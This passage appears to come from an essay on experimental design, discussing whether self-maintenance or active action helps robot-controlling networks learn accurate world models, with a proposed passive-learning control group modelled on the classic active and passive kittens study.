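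The design also reveals a problem for the upkeep hypothesis. In training, a flat battery and a missed delivery have the same effect, since both end a run and reduce the reward. If self-maintenance has an effect of its own, it must work in some other way. A robot that often runs out of power might see less of the building, but this would make its model poorer, not richer.

A fifth group of networks could test whether acting matters. They would learn only from recordings of the other robots, including their actions, much as the passive kittens saw what the active ones saw. If these networks learned equally accurate models, a system would not need to maintain itself or act to learn one.
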